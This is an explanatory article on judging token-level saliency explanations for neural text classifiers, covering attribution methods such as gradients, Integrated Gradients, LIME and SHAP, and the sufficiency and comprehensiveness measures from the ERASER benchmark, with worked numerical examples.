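# Sufficiency and Plausibility of Token-Level Saliency Explanations for Text Classifiers

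## What a highlighted explanation claims and how it can be judged

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to a class, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "acceptable" or "abusive" for an online comment. Many classifiers are neural language models with millions of numerical parameters, which don't directly show why a text received its label. A saliency explanation tries to show why by highlighting the words that supposedly drove the decision, such as "dull" and "tedious" in a negative film review. Researchers commonly test these highlights for sufficiency and plausibility, and a highlight can pass one test but fail the other. A highlight is sufficient if the classifier makes the same prediction from the marked words alone, and plausible if those words look like good reasons to a person.

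### From a text to a highlight

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unwatchable" might be split into "un", "watch" and "able". Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the model's layers adjust every vector based on the others, so "good" ends up with different numbers in "not good" than in "good fun". Developers first pretrain the model on a large body of unlabelled text, typically by having it predict missing words. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of labelled texts to produce a fine-tuned classifier.

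El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) give a typical example in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. They fine-tuned LegalBERT, a model pretrained on 12 gigabytes of English legal text, on 9,000 European Court of Human Rights cases to predict which of ten articles each applicant invoked. The model accepts at most 512 tokens and about 80% of the cases are longer, so they kept only the beginning and end of each long case. Highlights can't fall on the middle of a long case because that text isn't in the classifier's input.

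Every text begins with a special marker token, whose final vector summarizes the text. A last layer, the classification head, turns that vector into one score per class. If a text can have only one label, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, scores of 2 for "negative" and −1 for "positive" become probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. A legal case can concern several articles at once, so El Kacemi and colleagues instead used a sigmoid function, which gives each article its own probability between 0 and 1.

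For a text of *n* tokens, a saliency map is a list of *n* numbers, each an estimate of how much one token mattered to the classifier's prediction of a particular class for that text. An attribution method computes the list. Because a long list of numbers is hard to read, the usual next step is to keep the *k* highest-scoring tokens and drop the rest. The remaining tokens form a rationale, a subset of the input offered as the reason for a label. Human annotators also produce rationales, by marking the words they think support a label, and much of the evaluation described below compares machine rationales with human ones.

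### Two claims in one highlight

Highlighted words can mean either that the model used them or that they justify the label. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates the difference with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In this example, a model wrongly labels the review negative. "Iran" predicts negative reviews more reliably than "disappointed" does, since people also write "not disappointed", and changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes the prediction positive. If an explanation highlights "disappointed", it offers a reasonable justification, because that word is the best evidence in the sentence for a negative label, but it misleads readers about how the model works and hides a rule that most people would find objectionable.

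An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model relied on, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people, whether or not the prediction was right. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, call an explanation plausible if most people who see it agree that it explains the prediction well. In practice, researchers more often measure plausibility by how much a machine rationale overlaps with human ones. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes both properties from utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone do a task better.

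"The model used these words" is a loose statement. Jacovi and Goldberg list several things that a reader may infer from a highlight, and group the reasonable ones into two readings. Someone who reads the highlight as a summary assumes that the words were selected before the decision and include everything that informed it. Someone who reads it as evidence assumes only that the words support a decision already made on the full text, and would be enough for it. A saliency map fits the evidence reading better, because the attribution method runs after the classifier has processed the full text. If five highlighted words suffice for a prediction, the classifier may still have used the other two hundred.

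Both bundles include the idea that the highlighted words are enough for the decision, which helps explain why sufficiency became a standard test. The evaluator runs the classifier again on the rationale alone and notes how far the probability of the predicted class falls. A small fall counts in the highlight's favour. For the review above, the evaluator would feed in only "disappointed". If the probability of "negative" collapsed, the highlight would fail the test. But the probability might hold up even if "Iran" had weighed more in the original decision, because a text can contain two words that each suffice. Because sufficiency measures only one aspect of faithfulness, Sun describes it as a specific diagnostic, to be read alongside other properties of the explanation.

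### Why faithfulness needs its own test

The case for separating faithfulness from plausibility comes mainly from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper that later work on highlights often cites. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator that learns from human-written explanations will produce convincing ones, but there is no guarantee that they have anything to do with the classifier. The paper illustrates the harm with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because its plausibility discourages doubt.

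From this they draw rules for evaluating faithfulness. People should not rate it, because they cannot see what the model did; if they could, they would not need the explanation. The evaluation also should not use human-provided gold labels, because an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and a gold label brings in a view of what the model *should* have done.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging an explanation by whether it helps people make better decisions, although this measure looks more objective. A system could highlight random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve even though every highlight was random. Schlegel and colleagues, by contrast, want evaluation tied much more closely to human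 judgement. They propose metrics that learn from people's ratings and include faithfulness among the properties these metrics might capture. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection seems to me decisive against that part of the proposal, at least for ordinary classifiers, because ratings from people who do not know what drove a prediction can only teach a metric what looks faithful.

The remaining way to judge an explanation is to test it against the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the tests in use. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so an attribution method fails if it gives different maps for two models with the same predictions. The second is that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so the maps for those inputs should also be similar. The third, which they call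 the linearity assumption, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Sufficiency tests rely on the linearity assumption, because they treat a saliency map as a claim about which words matter and check it by erasing words. The assumption is clearly false for a phrase like "not good", and Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it.

They also object to treating faithfulness as a matter of yes or no. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so every method will misrepresent what the model did on some inputs, and a yes-or-no test would eventually fail them all. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the use at hand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view for a quite different kind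 of explanation. A result from El Kacemi and colleagues also fits this view. They added a penalty to the training of their legal classifier to try to reduce stereotyping. Classification performance did not change, but the sufficiency of the explanations got worse in all five training runs. The same attribution method can evidently work better for one classifier than for another that is equally accurate.

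Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact form of the faithfulness scale to the research community, and Sun still calls the validation of faithfulness measures an open problem. A sufficiency score suits the graded view because it is a number, but it does not provide a threshold for "faithful enough".

### From annotators' pens to a benchmark

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) originally introduced rationales to text classification in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* to train better classifiers from fewer labelled texts. They asked annotators to justify the label of a film review by highlighting phrases "that would tell someone to see the movie", or not to see it, and told them they did not need to mark everything. Human rationales of this kind are therefore incomplete justifications of a label.

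One annotator marked rationales in 1,800 reviews, averaging between eight and nine per review. The researchers then deleted one rationale at a time to make "contrast examples", and trained a linear classifier to be less sure of the label on these than on the original. For a positive review *x* and its contrast example *v*, the weights *w* had to satisfy *w·x* − *w·v* ≥ *μ*, where *μ* is the required margin, with some slack for noisy cases. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. They also trained classifiers on reviews without the rationales, and on the rationales alone. Both did worse than a classifier trained on the full text, and training on the rationales alone did worst. These experiments tested training, so they don't directly show what a finished model relies on. But evaluators of saliency maps now make the same two deletions, and the result was an early sign that words which satisfy a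 person may leave out much that a classifier can use.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, had the model choose its own rationale, with no human examples to copy. A generator selects words, and an encoder predicts the label from those words only. The two train together to minimise a cost with three parts:

‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ|zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here *z* is a string of ones and zeros that marks which words of the text *x* the generator keeps, and *y* is the correct rating. The first term penalises wrong predictions from the selected words, which makes sufficiency a training goal. The second penalises long selections, and the third penalises scattered ones. On beer reviews, the system selected phrases such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" for a five-star rating of a beer's appearance. It kept 14% of the words for appearance, and 96.3% of the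 selected words were in sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance.

Such a rationale can be worthless as an explanation, even though it seems faithful by construction because the encoder receives nothing else. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019) shows how this can happen. If the generator keeps only the first word of a text when the label is 0 and only the last word when it is 1, the encoder can learn to predict the label from the word's position. A one-word rationale is then perfectly sufficient. Yu and colleagues therefore added a condition called comprehensiveness, which requires the words outside the rationale to predict the label much less well than the words inside it. They enforced it with an additional network trained to predict the label from the remaining words, while the generator is trained to make that prediction fail.

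Jacovi and Goldberg tested this loophole by checking whether a separate classifier could recover the decisions of models of this type from only the pattern of kept and dropped positions, and none of the words. For the design of Lei and colleagues, it succeeded 69% of the time on film reviews, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 54% for the system in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which trains its selector and predictor separately. These results show that the pattern contained information about the decisions, but do not prove that the predictors used it. A saliency map for an ordinary fine-tuned classifier is less exposed to this failure, since the classifier never trained with a selector that could signal to it. However, such a classifier is handicapped by never having learned to read fragments.

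*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven datasets, from film reviews to reports of clinical trials, all with human rationales. It scores machine rationales for agreement with the human ones and, separately, for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, both measured as differences in a model's predicted probability. The ranking of methods depended on the measure. On film reviews, attention weights, the numbers a model uses to mix information between tokens, agreed better with annotators than LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text. Attention scored 0.417 and LIME 0.280, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But LIME did better on comprehensiveness, as removing its top words lowered the predicted probability by 0.187 on average, against 0.129 for attention. The two methods were almost level on sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues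 chose not to favour any one measure and described how best to measure faithfulness as an open question.

### Who needs which property

A developer who suspects that a classifier has learned a bad decision rule needs a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that highlights can help separate errors where the model relied on the wrong part of the text from errors where it misinterpreted the right part. The two kinds of error need different fixes, and highlights can separate them only if they are faithful to the model. In the film example, a faithful map would highlight "Iran", and the developer would discover the bad rule by seeing how implausible that word is as a reason for a negative label. A method tuned to please readers would highlight "disappointed", and the developer would look for a fault in how the model handles mild criticism.

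A content moderator may have to justify removing a post. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that removes a user's content must send a statement of reasons, including the grounds relied upon and the facts and circumstances of the decision. If the moderator reads the post and decides personally, the highlight helps them find the offending words, and its value lies mostly in its plausibility. How the classifier came to flag the post matters less, because the decision rests on the moderator's own judgement.

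That changes when the classifier's output decides the outcome and the moderator only passes on its highlight as the reason. Suppose the classifier responds to the name of an ethnic group, but the highlight falls on a swear word in the same post. The user appeals, argues about the swear word and perhaps wins, but the classifier keeps removing posts that mention the group. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it an ethical problem to pursue plausibility in machine explanations for a similar reason: the person who receives the explanation wants to understand the decision, but a system that pursues plausibility is designed to persuade. Their objection is much weaker when a person makes the decision and can answer for the reasons given.

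## Producing token scores and choosing which words to keep

The running example is an invented film review in which each word is a single token: "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". A fine-tuned classifier predicts "positive", and an attribution method ranks the tokens in the order "superb", "but", "acting", "thin", the second "is", then the rest. Another method could rank the same words differently for the same classifier, because methods define importance in different ways. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent, and that a saliency map has meaning only relative to those assumptions.

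### Gradients

The simplest methods measure how sensitive the classifier's output is to each token. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a vector *xᵢ* of *d* numbers. Let *f* be the logit for the class being explained, which is the classifier's score before softmax or sigmoid turns it into a probability. The gradient of *f* with respect to *xᵢ* is another vector of *d* numbers, *gᵢ*, each giving the rate at which the logit changes as the corresponding number in the embedding increases. One forward and one backward pass through the model produce the gradients for all tokens.

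There are three common ways to reduce the vector *gᵢ* to a single score:

L1 norm: Σₖ |gᵢₖ|

L2 norm: √(Σₖ gᵢₖ²)

Mean: (1/d) Σₖ gᵢₖ

If embeddings had only two numbers and a token's gradient was (3, −4), its L1 norm would be 7, its L2 norm 5 and its mean −0.5. Under the two norms, a token is important if a small change to its embedding could move the logit a lot in either direction. The norms are never negative, so "thin" can score high even if it pulls the prediction towards "negative". The mean has a sign, but large positive and negative components cancel out. Its sign is also hard to interpret, because it describes what would happen if every number in the embedding rose by the same amount, which no change of wording would do.

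Gradient times input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

sᵢ = Σₖ gᵢₖ · xᵢₖ

With the gradient (3, −4) and the embedding (2, 1), the score is their dot product, 6 − 4 = 2. The idea comes from linear models, where a coefficient times a feature's value is exactly what that feature adds to the output. In a neural network, the product estimates how far the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. A positive score means the token supports the class, and a negative score means it counts against the class.

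The slope often changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so every gradient score is zero, even though changing *x* to 0 would lower the output to 0. A classifier that gives its predicted class a probability very close to 1 can be on a similar flat stretch.

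### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to avoid this problem. The user first picks a baseline *b*, an input that should carry no information. The method then computes gradients at *m* points on the straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages them, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ᵢ f(b + (j/m)(x − b)), for j = 1 to m

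Here ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to token *i*, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. For the function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and ½ × 2 = 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, with enough steps, the scores of all tokens add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), a property called completeness. A token is therefore important if it accounts for a large share of the difference in output between the text and the baseline, and the sign of its score shows whether it raises or lowers the output.

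The number of steps has a limited effect. Sundararajan and colleagues describe 20 to 300 steps as workable. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports that increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 improved results for BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, in only a few settings.

The baseline matters much more. Its score should be near zero, because completeness distributes only the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score over the words, leaving the baseline's score unattributed. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use vectors of zeros. Other options are the embedding of the padding token, which fills up short inputs, the embedding of the mask token, which stands for a hidden word during pretraining, and the mean of all the model's embeddings, which *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological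 semantic markers* (2025) includes in its comparison. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask token on the grounds that the padding embedding is untrained and could lie close to a word with a specific meaning, while the model has learned to treat the mask as a stand-in for any word.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports measurements that support this for long texts. At 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 for a baseline of mask tokens and 1.12 for one of padding tokens. At ten tokens, about the length of the example review, the outputs were 0.48 and 0.97, so neither baseline was neutral. At one token, they were almost equal, at 1.36 and 1.40.

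Another weakness is that points between a baseline and a word don't correspond to any text. Some variants step through the embeddings of real words instead, but *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* leaves them out because they need a lot of computation and don't consistently improve results for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

### Removing words: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

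Other methods don't need access to the model's internals. Occlusion replaces one token at a time and records how far the class probability falls. A positive score means the probability was higher with the token in place. Occlusion misses words that duplicate each other. If "superb" and another word would each be enough for "positive", replacing either one alone changes the probability little, so both look unimportant.

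LIME removes many words at once. It works as follows:

1. Make altered copies of the text, each with a random subset of its words removed. Describe each copy by a string *z* of ones and zeros, where *zᵢ* = 1 means that word *i* is still there.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability *p*(*z*) of the class.
3. Give each copy a weight *π*(*z*) that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
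4. Fit a linear model to these results, by choosing the coefficients *w* that minimise Σ π(z) · (p(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)².

The coefficient *wᵢ* is the score of word *i*. It estimates how much the word's presence changes the probability, averaged over the altered copies, and is positive if the word raises the probability and negative if it lowers it. The linear model has no term for combinations of words, so if "but" matters only when "thin" is also present, LIME has to split that joint effect between the two words.

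The example has nine words, so it has only 2⁹ = 512 possible copies, few enough to try them all. A 200-word review has far too many, so LIME has to sample. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME is known to give different results when repeated on the same text. Using more copies helps up to a point. Bastings and colleagues got clearly better results with 1,000 copies than with 100, but little further improvement with 3,000.

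The scores also depend on how words are removed. Bastings and colleagues tried deleting words, replacing them with the mask token, and replacing them with the unknown-word token. Deletion did worst on average. *LIME-LLM* (2026) describes a version of LIME that uses fluent rewrites instead of broken text. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, this raised LIME's ROC-AUC by 34%. ROC-AUC measures how well a ranking places the words counted as important above the others. However, fluent rewriting often changes a whole phrase at once, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to one word.

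Shapley-value methods, the best known of which is SHAP, come from game theory. They add words to an empty text one at a time, measure how much each word changes the output, and average that change over all possible orders. The scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the empty one. Nine words have 362,880 possible orders, so practical versions approximate the average. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both divide up a total, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. When the inputs rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it limits the result, while the Shapley rule gives each input half. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

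### Attention weights

In each layer, the model uses attention weights to update a token's vector with a weighted sum over the vectors of all tokens. There are many layers, so a user has to combine their weights into one score per token. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) does this with attention rollout, which follows the weights from layer to layer and estimates how much each token contributes to the vector of the marker at the start of the text. Tokens that contribute a lot count as important.

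Attention scores have no sign and are the same for every class, because the classification head comes afterwards, so "thin" and "superb" could both score high. Rollout also assumes that layers mix tokens only in proportion to the attention weights. But DeYoung and colleagues point out that the model entangles its inputs, so a weight on the vector at the position of "superb" may reflect information from other words. Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight gives the scores a sign and ties them to a class, but does not undo the mixing.

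### Settings that change the map

A user can explain either the logit or the probability. In a two-class model with a single logit, the gradient of the probability *p* is the gradient of the logit times *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.95 this factor is 0.0475 for every token, so all gradient scores shrink by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many points with different values of *p*, so its ranking can change. This is consistent with Bastings and colleagues' finding that the choice made a difference for Integrated Gradients but hardly any for the other gradient methods. With more than two classes, the choice matters for more methods, because a word can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the logit of another.

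The user also has to choose which class to explain. For a test of faithfulness, this should be the class the model predicted, even when the prediction is wrong. In the two-class model, explaining "negative" instead of "positive" reverses the sign of every signed gradient score, so a word that counted against "positive" now counts toward "negative". The L1 and L2 norms don't change, so a gradient-norm map of the example review would highlight the same words for either class.

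People read whole words, so the user has to merge the scores of a word that is split into several tokens. Suppose "un", "watch" and "able" score 0.5, 0.1 and 0. "Unwatchable" then gets 0.6 if the user adds the scores, 0.5 if the user takes the highest, and 0.2 if the user averages them. A one-token word with a score of 0.4 ranks above "unwatchable" only under averaging. Adding preserves completeness, but favours words that the tokenizer splits. Users must also decide whether to keep the special markers at the start and end of the input. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, drop them before ranking, and still find that methods have built-in biases towards certain words and positions.

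### The top-k rule

The usual rule is to keep the *k* highest-scoring tokens. With *k* = 3, the rationale for the example is "but", "acting" and "superb". "Thin" scores just below these and is left out.

When scores are signed, "highest" can mean the largest absolute value or the largest signed value. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, note that people typically rank by absolute value. If "thin" had a large negative score, this would put it into a rationale for "positive", while ranking by signed value would put it last. The signed ranking makes more sense for a sufficiency test, because the rationale should contain words that support the prediction.

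The rule also needs a value for *k*. In the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues set *k* for each dataset to the average length of its human rationales. This makes the machine rationales about as long as the human ones, so the two are easier to compare. However, a classifier may rely on more or fewer words than people mark, so this choice makes a test of the model depend partly on the annotators. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that they had to pick some threshold, and they also report results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, although 1% and 5% of a nine-word sentence are less than one word.

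Setting *k*, the number of tokens to keep, to an average suits few individual texts. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) uses e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Annotators marked four tokens per pair on average, with a spread of three. If *k* is 4, a pair that depends on one word gets three extra words, and a pair that needs eight loses half of them. The pairs are between 5 and 113 tokens long, so four tokens are 80% of the shortest and less than 4% of the longest. A fixed *k* also ignores the scores, so it can keep one of two tokens with almost equal scores and drop the other, or include a token with a score near zero to reach *k*.

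Kamp and colleagues propose a *k* that varies from text to text. They keep each token that scores higher than both of its neighbours and higher than the text's average. In the example review, the rule excludes "thin" because its neighbour "but" scores higher. This again leaves "but", "acting" and "superb", if the low-ranked words are below average and the last word only has to score higher than the one before it. On e-SNLI, the rule kept an average of 4.5 tokens for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients.

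The same three researchers, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, later found a flaw in this rule. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), they shuffled each method's scores at random and applied the rule again. Integrated Gradients agreed no better with other methods than with its own shuffled scores. Using the average of only the positive scores as the threshold solved this and lowered *k* to between three and five for all six methods.

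### How much the methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues compare saliency maps from four methods for one film-review sentence classified by a BERT model. The token "eastwood" has the highest score under the gradient's L2 norm, the lowest under gradient times input and LIME, and a middling one under Integrated Gradients. A developer checking whether the classifier had linked certain names with a label would get no clear answer. Part of the disagreement may arise because the L2 norm has no sign, so a name that strongly favoured the opposite class could have a large norm and a very negative signed score. But Integrated Gradients is also signed, so this cannot explain why it gives the name a middling score.

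Neely and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two rankings order every pair of tokens. It is 1 if they agree on all pairs, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They applied it to two fine-tuned models: DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and a BiLSTM, an older and simpler type of network. The methods included DeepLIFT, which compares the model's internal activations with those for a baseline, and two approximations of SHAP. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT. The averages for the film reviews in the IMDb dataset were:

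| Pair of methods | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| LIME and attention | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.11 | 0.70 |

A value of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are meant to approximate the same quantity, but they barely agreed on DistilBERT. The much higher values for the BiLSTM suggest that much of the disagreement arises because transformers are hard to summarise with one number per token.

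These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement that someone reading only the highlights would see, because Kendall's tau gives the order of words like "the" and "is" as much weight as the order of the top words. Neely and colleagues show a sentence where almost all methods highlighted "technically", yet the average correlation was 0.01. Methods often agree more on the top-ranked words. In *PLEX* (2025), a new attribution method and LIME chose the same top word in nearly 80% of sentences in an emotion-detection task, though the overlap fell to about 50% for the top three words.

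Methods can also pick different words from the same phrase. Kamp and colleagues (2024) examined two-word phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". The plain gradient nearly always selected the noun, and in almost half of those cases gradient times input selected the determiner. Across all pairs of methods, token agreement was 0.61, where 0.5 means no overlap and 1 means identical choices. Choosing four tokens at random would give 0.54. When any two tokens from the same phrase counted as a match, agreement was 0.69, against 0.57 for random choices. The real margins over chance are probably smaller, because *k* varied and was often greater than four, which makes overlap more likely.

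Saliency methods still disagree on newer models. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, compared the top 20 tokens from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and occlusion. The average overlap, measured as shared tokens divided by all tokens in either set, was 0.27, which corresponds to eight or nine shared tokens out of 20. Agreement was lowest for a vaguely defined category that the model rarely recognised, and they conclude that methods agree more where the model performs better. This conclusion is at best a hypothesis, because it rests on one abstract per category.

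Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations match their intuition. This would select for plausibility, and it is open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people can't see what the model did. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that a method that disagrees with most others is more likely to be unfaithful. But the methods are not independent. On DistilBERT, the pairs with by far the highest correlations were those where one method builds on the other, so agreement among most methods may only reflect shared assumptions.

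## Computing sufficiency and comprehensiveness

To test a rationale, an evaluator runs the classifier on three inputs: the full text, the rationale alone, and the text without the rationale. The two measures that DeYoung and colleagues proposed in ERASER are differences between the resulting probabilities:

sufficiency = p(c | x) − p(c | r)

comprehensiveness = p(c | x) − p(c | x∖r)

Here *x* is the full text, *r* the rationale, *x∖r* the text without the rationale, and *c* the class that the classifier predicts for the full text. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the probability of *c* barely falls when the classifier is given only the rationale. It has a high comprehensiveness score, because the probability falls a lot when the rationale is removed. The name "sufficiency" is awkward, because a higher score means a less sufficient rationale.

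### A worked example

For the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", the top-k rule with *k* = 3 kept "but", "acting" and "superb". Suppose the classifier gives these probabilities (all invented):

| Input | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.92 |
| Rationale alone: "but acting superb" | 0.84 |
| Text without the rationale: "The plot is thin the is" | 0.30 |
| Three words picked at random | 0.55 |

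Sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.84 = 0.08, and comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.30 = 0.62. For the random words, sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37, so the rationale preserves the prediction much better than a random selection of the same length.

The probabilities from all three runs have to be for the same class. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) makes this explicit in its version of the formulas. In the example, the classifier switches to "negative", with a probability of 0.70, when the rationale is removed. An evaluator who recorded the probability of the winning class in each run would get a comprehensiveness of 0.92 − 0.70 = 0.22 and conclude that the rationale hardly mattered, although removing it reversed the decision.

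Both scores can be negative. If "but acting superb" had given 0.96, sufficiency would be −0.04, because the classifier would assign "positive" a higher probability from the rationale than from the full review. This can easily happen when the rest of the text contains evidence for the other class, such as "thin", and it counts in the rationale's favour. Negative comprehensiveness counts against the rationale, because removing the supposedly decisive words raised the probability of the predicted class. Scores can't go as far below zero as above it. With two classes, the predicted class starts at 0.5 or more, so neither score can be lower than −0.5, and for this review neither can be lower than −0.08.

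### Why one measure is not enough

Sufficiency measures whether the words in a rationale are enough for the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures whether the remaining words are not enough. Because the remaining words are also a selection from the text, a rationale's comprehensiveness equals their sufficiency score.

A rationale can score well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness, or the reverse. If a review contains two words that each suffice for the prediction, a rationale with only one of them has good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness. The reverse can happen with "not good" if the rationale is only "not", because removing "not" may overturn a negative prediction that the word would not produce by itself.

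Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can even rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is an artificial model with four input features, which can stand for four words. Rescaled so that the full text has a probability of 1, it gives these scores for three rationales of two words each:

| Rationale | Probability from rationale alone | Probability from the rest | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
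|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Words 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Words 2 and 3 are the best pair by sufficiency, and words 3 and 4 are the best by comprehensiveness. Removing word 1 alone lowers the probability by 0.60, and removing word 2 alone lowers it by 0.15, more than removing either word 3 or word 4. Occlusion would therefore select words 1 and 2, but this pair (first row) does worst on both measures because the model responds to combinations of words.

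Longer rationales tend to score better on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so using both measures does not solve the problem of length. A rationale that contains the whole text has a perfect sufficiency score of 0, and its comprehensiveness is the entire drop in the model's output from the full text to an empty one. A comparison between attribution methods is therefore fair only if they select the same number of tokens.

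### Averaging over several lengths

A method might do well at *k* = 3 and badly at *k* = 5. To depend less on one choice of *k*, DeYoung and colleagues also average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They adapted the idea from research on image classifiers, where evaluators remove regions of a picture in order of importance and track how the output changes. For comprehensiveness, the average is

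(1/6) Σⱼ [p(c | x) − p(c | x∖rⱼ)], for j = 0 to 5

where *r*₁ to *r*₅ are the rationales of the five lengths and *r*₀ is empty. The formula for sufficiency has *rⱼ* in place of *x∖rⱼ*. Researchers call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC.

Including the empty rationale in the average changes both scores, but not the ranking of attribution methods on a given classifier. For comprehensiveness, its term is zero because nothing has been removed, so averaging over only the five nonzero lengths gives a score that is a fifth higher. For sufficiency, its term is the drop on an empty input, which is the same for every method. Two papers that treat the empty rationale differently will therefore report different scores for the same explanations.

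For short texts, the average can depend heavily on the top-ranked word. If the evaluator rounds up, the five percentages of the nine-word review come to one, one, one, two and five words, so the top word alone determines three of the five terms. In a film review of 774 tokens, the average length in ERASER's Movies dataset, the same percentages give about 8, 39, 77, 155 and 387 tokens.

### The random baseline

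A low sufficiency score, such as 0.08, means little if any three words would score as well. The usual check is to give every token a random score, build rationales from these scores in the same way, and compute the same measures. A single draw is not enough, because three random words from the example include "superb" one time in three, and those draws would probably do much better than the rest. DeYoung and colleagues average over ten runs.

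Their results from 2020 show why the baseline matters. The classifier was BERT with a recurrent network on top, and the scores are averages over the different lengths. Each cell gives sufficiency, then comprehensiveness. FEVER is a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia.

| Token scores | Movies | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.097 / 0.129 | 0.122 / 0.037 | 0.583 / 0.105 |
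| Gradient | 0.112 / 0.142 | 0.136 / 0.059 | 0.472 / 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.093 / 0.187 | 0.014 / 0.212 | 0.389 / 0.437 |
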